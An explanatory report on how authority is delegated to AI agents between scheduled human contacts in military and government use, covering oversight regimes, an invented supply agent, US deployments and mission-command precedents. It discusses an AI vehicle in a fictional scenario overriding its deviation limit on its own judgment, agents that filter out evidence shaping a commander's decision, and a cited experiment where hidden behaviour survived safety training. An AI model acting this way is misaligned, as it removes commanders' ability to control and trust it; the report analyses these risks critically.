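# AI systems that act between scheduled human contacts in military and government use

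## How authority is delegated to an AI system between human contacts

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and taking actions. A chatbot user types each request after reading the last reply, while an agent's user states a goal and leaves the steps to the software. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN relayed this contrast in its report about agents and secret Pentagon documents. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) describes the usual parts of an agent: a model, which is a large set of learned numbers, and the tools, memory and planning loops around it. The model proposes a step, the surrounding software carries it out (for example, a database query or an order to a warehouse), and the result goes back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model's output indicates that the goal has been reached or something stops the process.

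Such a cycle can run for hours or days with nobody present, so someone has to decide beforehand what the agent may do. Its delegated authority is the set of actions that the responsible person or body lets it take without asking first. For everything else, it needs a clarification channel, which is a way to ask people questions and receive answers or corrected instructions. Escalation means passing a decision up through that channel before acting. The contact interval, which can be a minute or a month, is the time between two occasions when people answer questions or review the work.

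Armed forces and civil agencies now give agents real work, and the longer an agent runs between human contacts, the more depends on what people wrote down beforehand. The interval examined most closely here is a week. It is a case for analysis, as no known public record describes a defence deployment that people supervise only through weekly contact.

### In the loop, on the loop, and once a week

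Defence writers classify human control by the person's role in the system's actions. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each action. Siegel's *Army Pioneers Use of Generative AI “Data Minutes” for Multi-Domain Missions* cites Eric Jensen, a former special counsel in the Defense Department's legal office, who takes the term to mean that the machine cannot decide without a human. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. With a human out of the loop, the system acts without requesting human input or waiting for it.

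Periodic contact doesn't fit neatly into the categories "in the loop" and "on the loop", because they describe control over single actions and a weekly meeting covers a whole batch. With a human in the loop, a person has the chance to catch an error before it does any harm. With a human on the loop, the error takes effect unless the person monitoring the system notices and reacts quickly enough. Under periodic contact, every action since the last meeting has already taken effect by the time anyone reviews it, and the reviewer can only reverse it or change the instructions for the next period.

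Detection delay is the time between a wrong action and the moment a responsible person learns of it. An irreversible action is one whose effects nobody can undo at the next contact. At a weekly meeting, staff can correct many errors if the detection delay is short and the actions are reversible, but they cannot restore a crate of medicine that spoiled before the meeting.

Real arrangements mix all of these. An agent might need approval for any purchase above a certain sum, work under human supervision during office hours, and report its other actions every Monday. It is therefore useful to ask which regime covers each of a system's actions, since a single label for the whole system hides these differences.

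### Three reasons why nobody answers

An agent that gets no reply may be in any of three quite different situations, and people often discuss them as one.

A communications link may fail because of a fault, bad terrain or enemy jamming. The resulting gap in contact is unplanned, and nobody knows how long it will last. The agent cannot ask for instructions and its commander cannot call it off, because both messages would need the broken link. For decades, uncrewed aircraft have carried a stored response to a lost link, such as circling for a while and then flying home.

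With scheduled contact, the communications link usually works between meetings, but the people are absent by arrangement and for a known time. NASA's Mars rover teams work in roughly this way. They typically send a batch of commands for the Martian day and look at the results later. Because the agent has the timetable, it can save its questions for the next meeting and put off a doubtful task until shortly afterward. Someone with the right access can still switch the agent off between meetings.

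Some agents run alone because nobody has time to watch them. The communications link works and a human is formally on the loop, but that person has other duties, or the output arrives faster than anyone can read it. Ceder (2026), in *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*, reported a claim by Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of that command, that an agent could complete in two days work that took an analytics support officer six months. Eubank made the claim at a conference, and no published measurement supports it. If it is accurate, and checking the work takes only a tenth as long as doing it, two days of output would keep one reviewer busy for about thirteen working days. Unless the command finds more reviewers or checks only samples, the human check would become a formality even though nobody decided that it should.

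This last situation is probably the most dangerous of the three because the plan wrongly assumes that a person is watching. Drone designers expect the link to fail and prepare for it, and designers of a weekly channel know that the agent will be alone between contacts. When everyone believes that a person is watching, nobody has a reason to write down what the agent should do if no answer comes. The remedies also differ. A second supervisor could relieve an overworked one but would not restore contact with a jammed aircraft, which may need a better radio.

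### An invented supply agent

Suppose a defence ministry uses an AI agent to allocate spare parts, generators, cold-weather clothing and medical stores. The agent makes 200 allocation decisions a day, or 1,400 a week, and one officer answers its questions for an hour each Monday. Its instructions include the line "give priority to units preparing to deploy".

The ministry, the agent, the officer and all the figures are invented, but the line of work is plausible. AI-driven supply chain management is one of three lines of effort in the US Army's Project ARIA, which grew out of a September 2025 exercise with company chief executives, according to Army public affairs text in EIN Presswire's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. Supply is also a good test because no single decision looks dramatic. No one would consult a general about forty generators,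 but units depend on such decisions, and some are hard to reverse.

The Monday hour is for answering questions and is far too short for anyone to review 1,400 decisions. The officer therefore mostly learns about the cases in which the agent flagged a doubt. If the agent misread an order and flagged no doubt, that case does not come up on Monday.

The other feature is the instruction itself, which sounds clear but is hard to apply. A battalion with a written order to leave in three weeks is preparing to deploy. It is less clear whether the same is true of a battalion on standby with no date, one training for a rotation next year, or one whose departure was postponed yesterday in a message that never reached the supply system. The instruction also doesn't specify how much priority to give. It could mean first call on everything in the depot, or it could only break ties between otherwise equal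 requests.

### The seven parts of a delegation

A full delegation to the supply agent has seven parts: a task, permissions, prohibitions, standing instructions, a contact interval, a default on silence and a means of revocation. People tend to write the first few with care and leave the rest to custom, as they would when briefing a colleague, but the agent, unlike a colleague, cannot ask them questions between contacts.

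The task defines the agent's goal and what counts as achieving it well. "Allocate stock" names an activity without saying what a good allocation is. A full task would be "keep every unit above its minimum holding at the lowest transport cost", which would lead to different shipments from "fill requests as fast as possible". If the ministry doesn't specify a goal, the agent infers one from the wording, past records or whatever measure of success its software reports. The officer may then spend Monday correcting individual shipments when the problem is the goal the agent inferred.

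Permissions list the actions and systems open to the agent. A list might allow the agent to move stock between depots and book transport, but it also needs to cover whether the agent may take back items already promised to another unit or buy from an outside supplier. Without a list, the agent may do whatever its accounts and passwords allow, which usually reflects what was convenient when someone set them up. It could then cancel a promised delivery without breaking any rule, even though nobody had decided to give it that authority.

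An agent needs prohibitions as well as permissions because real permissions are broad. A perfect list of narrow permissions would make prohibitions redundant, but "Move stock between depots" covers thousands of possible transfers, including one that empties a field hospital's reserve to supply a unit preparing to deploy. A prohibition rules out such transfers even when the task seems to call for them. Without it, the agent has to weigh the hospital against the priority rule, and the ministry learns only afterwards how it weighed them.

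Standing instructions, such as the priority line, guide the choice among permitted actions. Without the priority line, the agent still needs some order of service, so it will fall back on first come, first served, or the nearest depot, or a pattern in last year's data. Any of these may be sensible, but no responsible person will have chosen it. A vague instruction has a similar effect and is harder to notice, because the officer believes that the ministry has made the choice.

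A known contact interval helps both the agent and the officer supervising it judge the consequences of waiting. Suppose that on Tuesday the agent cannot determine which of two units should get the last forty generators, and the only lorry leaves on Wednesday. If its instructions mention the Monday meeting, the agent can at least work out that an answer will come too late for this lorry. If they don't, it has no basis for deciding whether to wait an hour or a month. Without a known interval, the officer also cannot judge how many decisions have gone out under a bad instruction before anyone could correct it.

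The default on silence determines what happens to the generators on Tuesday. The agent can wait, act within limits, or stop. Waiting avoids a wrong allocation but leaves both units without power for six days. Acting within limits might mean sending each unit half, or sending all forty to the nearer unit on the condition that they can come back next week, but this only works if somebody has said which actions count as reversible. Stopping is the bluntest choice, since one doubtful case can hold up hundreds of clear ones if the whole agent stops. If the ministry has chosen none of these, the agent's behavior depends on the model's training and accidents of its software, and may change with the next version of the model. This is the easiest of the seven parts to forget, and perhaps the most important for a system that spends most of the week without human contact.

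Revocation is the power to withdraw authority. The delegation needs to specify who holds this power, how fast it takes effect, and what happens to unfinished actions. Revocation also needs to be separate from the clarification channel. If only the officer at the Monday contact can suspend the agent, and only during that hour, a fault that a depot clerk spots on Tuesday will continue for six more days. Cutting off the agent's access also does not stop lorries already on the road. For systems that may lose their link, authority can lapse automatically unless someone renews it, so that revocation does not depend on a message getting through.

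A long interval between human contacts is tolerable when a system has tight permissions and a cautious default, but reckless when it has broad permissions and no cautious default. It is therefore hard to tell whether a system is under control just from knowing that people check it "daily" or "weekly".

### What the United States military has made public

The seven parts can serve as a checklist for the systems that the US Department of Defense (called the Department of War by the Trump administration) was running or planning in late 2026. Much of the checklist stays blank, though classified or internal documents may well contain some of the missing answers.

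The widest deployment is GenAI.mil, a platform that gives staff access to commercial AI models. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported that the Pentagon unveiled it in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Google's Gemini came first, and ChatGPT and Grok followed on 31 August 2026, with clearance for sensitive but unclassified data. Users can also build their own agents. According to Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, cited 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents around the start of July. *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a Defense One page that Google paid for, later gave a vendor's figure of more than half a million agents.

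The figure is also easy to misread, because public figures do not separate custom agents that do substantial work from those that do simple tasks. One agent that a Pentagon team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15, according to the team leader in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. But a "custom agent" can also be a saved set of instructions that helps someone fill in a travel form, where a person starts each run and reads the result. The department has not published a contact interval for custom agents or a common approval step for what they do.

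Even less is known about AI use on secret networks. On 1 May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight firms, including Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon Web Services, to put their AI on networks for secret and more highly classified material. The announcement gave no date for the models' availability, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). UNIAN's report, which draws on the trade outlet Defence Express, treats the agreements as the point at which agents may handle secret work, and adds that the operations are unknown and likely to remain so.

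Some of the contract language is public. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* allows all lawful uses but bars the department from using the system to take over "high-stakes decisions that require approval by a human decisionmaker" under existing law and policy. That clause adds no approval step of its own, so if no other rule requires approval for moving generators, the clause doesn't either. OpenAI adds that it can check compliance itself by running classifiers, which are programs that flag forbidden uses. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google stands by a consensus against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". It also reports that Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, objected that the company cannot veto any use and relies on aspirational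 wording. San Mateo Daily Journal's *US military reaches deals with 7 tech companies to use their AI* cites an unnamed source who said one firm's agreement calls for human oversight of any mission in which the AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously. None of the published wording specifies how often that oversight must happen, so a weekly check could arguably satisfy it.

Anthropic, the firm missing from the list, disagreed with the department about who should write what this report calls the prohibitions. The company had asked for stricter contractual limits on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous weapons. Vincent recounts that the department insisted on any lawful use and declared the company a supply-chain risk, and that a federal judge ruled against the government in August.

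Agent Network comes closer to the use of force. The department launched it on 25 June 2026 with the regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The release also says that the network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. According to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, officials plan to begin with military decision-making and predictive targeting, and say people will keep "supervisory roles".

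The declared approval step comes at target selection. Before then, the agents must decide which reports to read, which signals to combine and which findings to omit, and the commander does not see any options they leave out. The department has not published who reviews those choices or how often, and it gives no contact interval for this part of the work.

The planned Autonomous Warfare Command would be an organisation for autonomous systems on a much larger scale. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it on 30 September 2026, together with a preparatory effort named Project Agincourt (MeriTalk, *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*). A 30 November memo obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*) sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first operating capability.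 The approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems in large numbers and to win "the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more than you do.

According to the National Law Review, the president can create the command under existing law, but its commander would need Senate confirmation, and the budget powers Hegseth wants may need legislation. A Senate defence bill includes a similar command. The Army's related plans for fielding by fiscal year 2028 include both autonomous resupply by watercraft and autonomous fires, so supply and weapons are moving through the same programme. The milestones Vincent lists concern career fields, acquisition powers and appointments, but none sets a contact interval or specifies which decisions a person must approve.

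Army Cyber Command has disclosed more. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington to train agents for jobs that its people already do, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst. By the summer, 17 agent elements were scanning the military network daily, according to SC Media's *Army establishes new task force to explore AI in cyber command*. Each agent must pass a job qualification before it gets a mission, and Eubank said that the command had "not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf", as quoted in TechRadar's *US Army’s AI agents are learning real cyber jobs*. In October he said, in remarks reported in MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026), that every machine team checks in with its human team daily and that the humans check the work, with retraining if it falls short. The daily check-in is the only documented contact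 interval in this field. According to Ceder, a governance board inside the command decides whether an agent may do a given task unsupervised.

That covers several of the seven parts: the task, the interval, and a procedure for widening permissions. Eubank also said that all work has a human in the loop, which is harder to reconcile with the rest. If a person approved every action, the daily check-in would add little oversight. If people review a day's work at a time, the arrangement is periodic contact at one-day intervals, and "human in the loop" makes it sound more closely supervised than it is. TechRadar reports that staff review output before directing the next task, which suggests something in between. The command has not said publicly what an agent does when it needs an answer before the next check-in.

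The Army's next step is Project Griffin, which is to produce agents that both detect and respond to intruders on its networks, within parameters that a human operator sets. MeriTalk reported that the Army had chosen two companies from more than 100 submissions. The parameters and the rule for attacks that fall outside them are not public.

Nichols, who learned command in the US military, runs dozens of AI agents in a Maryland basement on six graphics cards and a stack of Mac minis. Their mission is to buy underpriced computer hardware before scalpers do. They work around the clock and continue to act within his intent even when nobody can reach him. He acknowledges that the project is a hobby, and he wants the Defense Department to organise its own agents on the same principle.

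There are three positions on how to limit an agent's authority. Some hold that a commander should state the purpose and the limits, let agents work out their own actions from that intent, and take responsibility for the risk. Others hold that a person must decide at every consequential step, and that an agent with nobody to ask should wait until it can reach someone. A third group doesn't trust agents to interpret their orders correctly or overseers to pay attention, so it relies on limits enforced outside the AI system, such as accounts the system cannot open and budgets it cannot exceed.

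## The case for delegating by commander's intent

Supporters of delegation by intent start from a military problem much older than computers. A force that needs permission to act can't act when it loses contact with its commanders, and an enemy who knows this will attack its communications. Even when the link works, the answer may come too late to be useful. Supporters would therefore give an AI agent what a good junior officer gets: a purpose, some limits and the freedom to choose its actions within those limits.

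### Mission command between people

Armies call this practice mission command. The US Army traces the idea to Prussian reforms after Napoleon's victory at Jena, when reformers realised that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who took over that staff in 1857, warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's jobs and ends up with more than he can do. The warning applies to the officer with the Monday hour, who could never answer a question about every shipment.

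The commander's intent is a short statement of an operation's purpose and desired end state. The U.S. Army doctrine publication *Mission Command* (2019) says it should fit into a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. The orders that go with it specify the result but not the method. In April 1864, for example, Ulysses Grant told William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's war resources. Grant left the method to Sherman but asked to see his plan. Six days later, Sherman replied with the aim restated in his own words, so Grant could check that Sherman had understood it before the troops marched. Soldiers now call such a reply a back-brief.

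Under the doctrine, subordinates who have time should report the new situation and recommend a course of action. If they can't reach their commander, they must depart from orders that no longer fit, provided that they stay within the commander's intent. If they are unsure whether to ask or act, they should act. The Army's field regulations of 1905 are even more directly relevant to a weekly channel, because they directed officers to avoid detailed instructions when an order would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change on the way.

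The Army illustrates this with the invasion of Sicily. On the night of 9 July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots blew 3,400 American paratroopers far from their drop zones. Small groups cut communications lines, blocked roads and attacked any enemy positions they found, and German reports overstated their numbers by up to a factor of ten. Doctrine writers naturally pick successes, but the paratroopers would have achieved very little if they had waited for new orders.

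Commanders who delegate this way still keep some decisions for themselves, check on their subordinates and remain responsible for what those subordinates do. The U.S. Army also tells commanders to set the level of control according to training, trust, risk and the legal and ethical ambiguity of the situation. By that standard, a newly installed agent would begin under tight control and might earn more freedom later.

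### Agents as subordinates

Nichols, a US Air Force cyber officer writing in a personal capacity, treats AI agents as subordinates, which he judges by whether they carry out the commander's intent when nobody can reach them. An agent that works only while in contact with a supervisor fails this test, however capable it is.

Many agents depend on a model that runs on a vendor's servers. If a unit loses its link, it also loses the model, and the agent can no longer act on the commander's intent. Nichols therefore wants units to run models on hardware within their reach. He adds that a dispute can cut off a model just as jamming can, and cites this year's order for federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

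Nichols would also decide what to entrust to an agent by qualifying it for particular missions, much as the military certifies units. Technical officers would test it again whenever someone retrained the model. General measures of ability don't help him much, because the underlying results are so uneven. In data from METR, a nonprofit that tests the length of tasks AI systems can complete, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but failed twice on a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved.

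His proposal is modest. About half a dozen officers would each command a unit of agents for a year. Each unit would have ten people, including one who certifies the technology and a lawyer who sets authorities and boundaries before each mission. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations, and he would not yet let them carry out physical attacks.

The proposal has little evidence behind it. Nichols is confident that agents can receive intent because he learned to convey it by trial and error in his basement. When his agents fail, he loses his own money, and he concedes that nobody audits him. His experience is a fair argument for running the pilots, but it isn't enough for a ministry to plan a depot on.

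### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) presents a more formal version of this case. It proposes replacing meaningful human control, the standard in international debate that people must keep real understanding of and influence over the use of force. The paper interprets this standard as direct oversight by a person who can step in at any time. Such oversight needs a dependable communications link, which the enemy can attack, and it gives up much of the speed that made autonomy attractive. In the proposed model, the commander issues mission orders and the system acts alone within limits on its behaviour that testers have certified beforehand.

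Hepworth and colleagues credit the term to a 2023 paper by Devitt, who used it for something closer to a written instruction. She modeled it on the advance care directive, in which patients record how doctors should treat them if they can no longer speak for themselves. Hepworth and colleagues' system goes further by working out its own actions from the intent.

In the paper's fictional example, a soldier is badly wounded and air evacuation is too dangerous, so the commander assigns the job to an uncrewed ground vehicle that experts trained and certified for such missions months earlier. The vehicle offers three routes. The commander picks the partly covered one, tells the vehicle to prioritize concealment over speed, and orders it to notify him with a recommendation if a deviation would add more than 5% to the journey time. The vehicle confirms the order in a back-brief and leaves. When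 dust could reveal its position, it slows down, which adds 2 to 3% to the journey time, and reports the change.

Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only acceptable detour would add 7%. The vehicle requests guidance, but the message fails in a communications dead zone, and the vehicle takes the detour anyway. The commander hears about it partway through and approves.

Hepworth and colleagues see this as mission command working as it should, because the vehicle served the larger purpose of saving a life. A human driver would probably have done the same. But the order told the vehicle to notify the commander without specifying what to do if the notice didn't get through, so the vehicle chose what to do. By the time the commander learned that his apparent limit was only a preference, the vehicle was already on the detour. That is easy to forgive with a wounded man on board and two percentage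 points at stake. The same reasoning could have ended very badly if the limit had been meant to keep the vehicle away from a village or a minefield.

The argument also relies too heavily on the story. In a 2020 assessment for the Association of the United States Army, Bunker judged that shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative apply to machines only in part. Hepworth and colleagues raise all four to "yes", with qualifications for understanding and initiative, and cite the vehicle's conduct as justification. Since they wrote the story themselves, that conduct illustrates their model but does not test it. They do leave mutual trust at "no", and they acknowledge that nobody has measured, formalised or even defined a machine's understanding in a human-machine team. An engineer would also have to turn the commander's intent into a form that the machine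 can act on.

### Submarines under orders

Ballistic-missile submarines look like the best precedent for this view. They hide for months with nuclear weapons on board, and their usefulness depends on surviving an attack that may destroy everyone who could give them orders.

American practice, however, does not delegate the most important decision, whether to fire a nuclear weapon. The commander runs the patrol, but according to the U.S. Naval Institute (1988), the crew needs a positive command before it may use the weapon. That command is an emergency action message from the president or a successor. The crew checks the message, which, according to the Naval Submarine League, includes an authentication value that must match, bit for bit, a sealed one on board that no one can reach alone. If no message comes, the missiles stay in their tubes. The drawback, according to the Naval Institute's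 article, is that the weapon is ineffective if communications fail.

Britain normally uses much the same route, sending the launch decision to the boat as an encrypted message (Forces News, *'Letter Of Last Resort' Will Be One Of Boris Johnson's First Tasks*). In case no government is left to send one, each new prime minister writes four identical letters by hand, one for each missile submarine. Each boat keeps its letter unread in a safe inside another safe, according to Forces News' *The mysterious instructions to Britain's Trident-armed subs in case of nuclear apocalypse*.

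A submarine commander may open the letter only after checking that command has really gone silent. The War Zone's *Letters Of Last Resort Are Post-Apocalyptic Orders for UK Vanguard Sub Crews* describes trying different methods of picking up signals from several levels of naval and defence command, and searching for new editions of the BBC's *Today* programme. The commander then waits for a set period, rumoured to be a few days. The letter's contents are secret, but the Guardian reported in 2016 that the options were said to include retaliating, going to Australia, joining the US command if it still exists, and using one's own judgment. According to tompashby's *Command options for PMs’ apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* (2026), the Ministry of Defence said in July 2026 that it held nothing to show whether that list was right. The ministry also doesn't keep old letters, so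 historians cannot check what earlier prime ministers wrote.

A letter of last resort is a very pure example of a default on silence, because an elected leader chooses the instruction in advance, the crew must confirm the silence before using it, and nobody can ask a follow-up question. Three of the four reported options settle the basic choice in London before the patrol, and only "use your own judgment" leaves it to the commander. A prime minister may have chosen that option, but neither country's system assumes that a cut-off crew should work out from a general purpose whether to fire. The submarine example supports delegating the patrol and writing down beforehand what silence means, but it gives much less support to open-ended intent when the action is irreversible.

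### Rovers behind the Sun

The Mars rovers are a closer match for a weekly channel because their teams know when contact will stop and resume. About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars, and hot gas from the Sun's outer atmosphere can garble radio signals. A garbled command could make a spacecraft do something unexpected, so NASA prefers to send no commands for about two weeks.

Before the break in the autumn of 2021, the Perseverance team checked that the rover was in a safe place, stowed its robotic arm and sent it a few weeks' worth of commands. NASA described these as three master plans of six Martian days each, run in sequence. The team had checked that the plans would keep power, temperature and data volume stable. Such preparation takes months. The break mostly affects commands sent to Mars, not data coming back. During one such break, NASA expected to receive health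 reports from its Mars spacecraft on all but two days, when the planet would be fully behind the Sun.

During a solar conjunction, when NASA pauses commands to Mars, a rover keeps taking observations and measurements, but its team rules out almost everything that could endanger it. Teams ruled out driving and arm movements for the rovers during one conjunction (NASA, *Mars Missions to Pause Commanding in June, Due to Sun*) and ruled out driving again at the next (NASA, *For Moratorium on Sending Commands to Mars, Blame the Sun*). A rover that hears nothing from Earth continues with its list of planned work. If it detects a serious fault, it drops that work and enters a safe mode, in which it protects itself and waits for Earth. The method has held up well, most recently in January 2026, when both rovers sent new images after about three weeks (Behind the Black, *Communications resume with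 Mars*, 2026).

A soldier gains authority on losing contact, whereas engineers reduce a rover's authority when it is about to lose contact. Both rules suit their settings. A platoon that waits may lose the battle, while a rover loses little by waiting three weeks, and nobody can send a mechanic if it tips over. The choice between the rules depends on whether waiting would do more harm than an error that nobody can repair before the next contact. A weekly channel to a supply depot is scheduled, like the rover's, and for many of its decisions a few days' delay does little harm. A defence ministry would be following the wrong precedent if it adopted the Army's rule there just because the users are military.

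### What an agent has in common with a crew or a rover

Under Army doctrine, trust between soldiers rests on shared background, education, professional language and hardship. A submarine officer has spent years learning what superiors mean by their orders, and has seen colleagues praised and punished for how they interpreted those orders. A language model may have learned a good deal of published doctrine and can often explain it well, but it hasn't spent years with its commander and doesn't know what the people it works with take for granted.

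An officer also answers to military law, but Nichols accepts that an agent does not, since it has no career to end and no guilty mind that a court could recognise. He holds the commander fully responsible. That may settle who is to blame, but it does not restrain the agent during the week.

Nichols also argues that a hundred lieutenants given an unclear order will probably misunderstand it in different ways, and some will get it right. But a hundred agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake on the same day. The small groups in Sicily could withstand a few bad decisions because the other groups were making their own decisions.

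An agent doesn't automatically have the rover's protections either. The rover can do only a limited number of things, while what an agent can do depends on the accounts it can use. Engineers can restrict those accounts and build in a safe mode, but a rover enters safe mode when its instruments or software detect a problem, such as low power. If an agent misreads "preparing to deploy" and ships the wrong crates, its systems still report normal operation, so safe mode isn't triggered.

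Supporters reply that testing can stand in for shared background. Commanders judge people largely by how they perform in training, since they can't see into a subordinate's mind. Hepworth and colleagues call the machine equivalent functional confidence, meaning that the commander relies on the system within defined bounds and the system doesn't have to trust anyone in return. Testing an agent also has advantages over testing people, because staff can run it through thousands of missions with the link switched off, change one detail at a time, and then deploy the exact version that passed. Testers also need to know why the agent acted. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, the columnist Joey Gagnard urges the Pentagon to demand software that logs why it chose one course of action over another.

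This reply is largely convincing for routine work. If the ministry tests the agent on 3,000 representative past decisions and it gets every one right, we can be 95% confident that its true error rate is at most about one in a thousand. This follows from a standard statistical rule that divides three by the number of trials. At 1,400 decisions a week, that rate would allow one or two errors a week, which a depot can probably tolerate if the goods can be returned.

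The rule works only if future decisions resemble the ones in the test, but commanders write an intent because they expect situations that no one has foreseen. Rehearsal can include only the surprises that testers think of, and METR's uneven results suggest that a model that succeeds at a hard task may still fail at an easier one. A model might also behave differently in a test. Nichols himself cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained hidden behaviour into models and found that it survived safety training. Certification can therefore justify delegation within the tested range of work. Outside that range, shared background gives a commander some reason to trust a human officer, but certification gives no such reason to trust a model. Experiments are needed to find out whether agents hold to an intent over long tasks.

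### The supply agent under this view

A ministry that followed this approach would first rewrite the line "give priority to units preparing to deploy". It might tell the agent that units with a written departure order must leave on time and fully equipped, that no hospital may fall below ten days of stores, and that the depots must keep enough in reserve for one unexpected battalion. These instructions explain what the priority is for, so the agent can reason from that purpose when two requests conflict.

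Writing such a statement may be harder than it looks. War Room, the US Army War College's online journal, describes the Army's long struggle to practise mission command away from the battlefield. Its analysis of 52 student research projects found that overly bureaucratic processes on home bases were among the obstacles. Supply is bureaucratic work of this kind, and people who have always run depots by form and procedure may well write another procedure when asked for a statement of intent.

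The Monday hour would also change from working through individual questions to hearing a back-brief, in which the agent restates the intent and explains how it plans to treat awkward cases. If the agent proposes to count a battalion on standby with no date as "preparing to deploy", the officer can correct that reading in a minute, before it affects hundreds of shipments. The officer would keep some decisions, such as any use of hospital reserves, and the agent would have to pass rehearsals on past records before it received authority over the rest.

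Suppose two units want the last forty generators on Tuesday, and the lorry leaves on Wednesday. The agent would decide who gets them. If only one unit has a written departure order, the agent would give them to that unit. If neither has one, it would choose the allocation that is easiest to reverse. Under army doctrine, subordinates should report what they intend to do and then go ahead unless the commander refuses. The agent would therefore post its plan before the lorry leaves, although perhaps nobody would read it until Monday.

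Some errors would remain. For example, the battalion whose postponement never reached the supply system would still receive its cold-weather clothing. Supporters of this view accept such errors because a later lorry can bring the clothing back. A human quartermaster working from the same order would make the same mistake unless someone had mentioned the postponement informally.

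## The case for a human decision at every consequential step

Opponents of delegation by intent worry less about reversible decisions, such as sending a battalion too much winter clothing, than about irreversible ones, such as a missile strike or a shipment that empties a hospital's reserve. A commander who writes an order in advance decides about a type of case, using what they know that day, but the system acts on a particular case, which may differ in a way that matters. Better drafting can't fully solve this problem, because some of the relevant facts don't exist yet when the commander writes the order. On this view, a person has to look at the case itself before the system acts.

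### What the law of war asks for

Most people who hold this view come to it from the debate about weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) lists an attacker's main duties, which are to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm, and take feasible precautions. It also reports that the UN human rights office has raised concerns about whether machines can make such complex assessments. Proportionality is especially hard to settle in advance because it requires weighing civilian harm against military advantage, and both can change within hours. Destroying a bridge may give an army a large advantage on the morning of an enemy advance but almost none the next day.

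The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a civilian bus that carries military personnel for a while, then returns to purely civilian use before a weapon strikes it. The decision to attack could have been lawful when it was made but wrong by the time the weapon hit. A longer contact interval leaves more time for such changes, and a commander who cannot reach the weapon cannot update it when they happen.

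The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the rest to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A tank is unlikely to become a civilian object between the order and the strike, while a soldier can surrender or be wounded within seconds and gain the law's protection. The ICRC therefore doesn't require a person to approve every shot, and accepts some authority granted in advance as long as the target's status is stable. That seems right, and the same test is useful outside weapons, because a ministry can delegate more safely when the facts behind a decision change slowly compared with the time between human contacts.

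### The choices an agent makes first

Even when a person makes the final decision, an agent may already have settled much of it. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) examines agents that combine reports from many sensors into one picture of the battlefield. People specified in advance what older software should flag or discard, but an agent built on a language model can choose which sensors to consult, which report to trust when several conflict, and when to ask a human.

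Davidovic compares such an agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor the evidence of guilt but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor brings charges in good faith, but the officer has determined the outcome. An operator who approves a strike based on the agent's account of the situation is in the prosecutor's position, and Davidovic calls that approval "window dressing".

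This is a serious problem for delegation by intent, because the agent's own reasoning comes between the commander's purpose and the result. In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) call a system's unanticipated actions "insubordination by algorithm" when they exceed the commander's intent. They also doubt that better records would solve the problem, because a log can show which data carried the most weight in a recommendation but can't justify acting on it. The logs that Joey Gagnard wants the Pentagon to demand would therefore help investigators but wouldn't resolve Annett and Giordano's objection.

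Davidovic's argument also weakens the case for requiring a human decision at every consequential step. If the agent determines the outcome by selecting the evidence, a person who approves the last step adds little. Davidovic accepts this and sees a ban on such agents in these roles as the logical conclusion, but she considers a blanket ban unrealistic. She urges governments to stop counting nominal human involvement as a safety measure. She would put more effort into testing and into guardrails that don't rely on a language model to interpret them.

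Anyone who still wants a person at every consequential step must therefore count the selection of evidence as one of those steps. For the Pentagon's Agent Network, people would have to check what the agents leave out as well as the options they present. Davidovic thinks that nobody could do this in real time for an agent that reads thousands of data streams, and that a second AI system monitoring the first would raise the same questions. Her argument is conceptual, and its practical importance depends on how often an agent's selection changes a commander's decision, which researchers would have to measure.

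### A decision owed to the people affected

The moral argument is that machines should not make life-and-death decisions, even if they would kill fewer civilians by mistake than soldiers do. The ICRC has urged states for years never to leave such decisions to machines, according to ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026). A person can understand what the victim would lose, and can hesitate. Annett and Giordano add that moral reasoning involves imagining alternatives and understanding other people's suffering, which they believe current AI systems cannot do.

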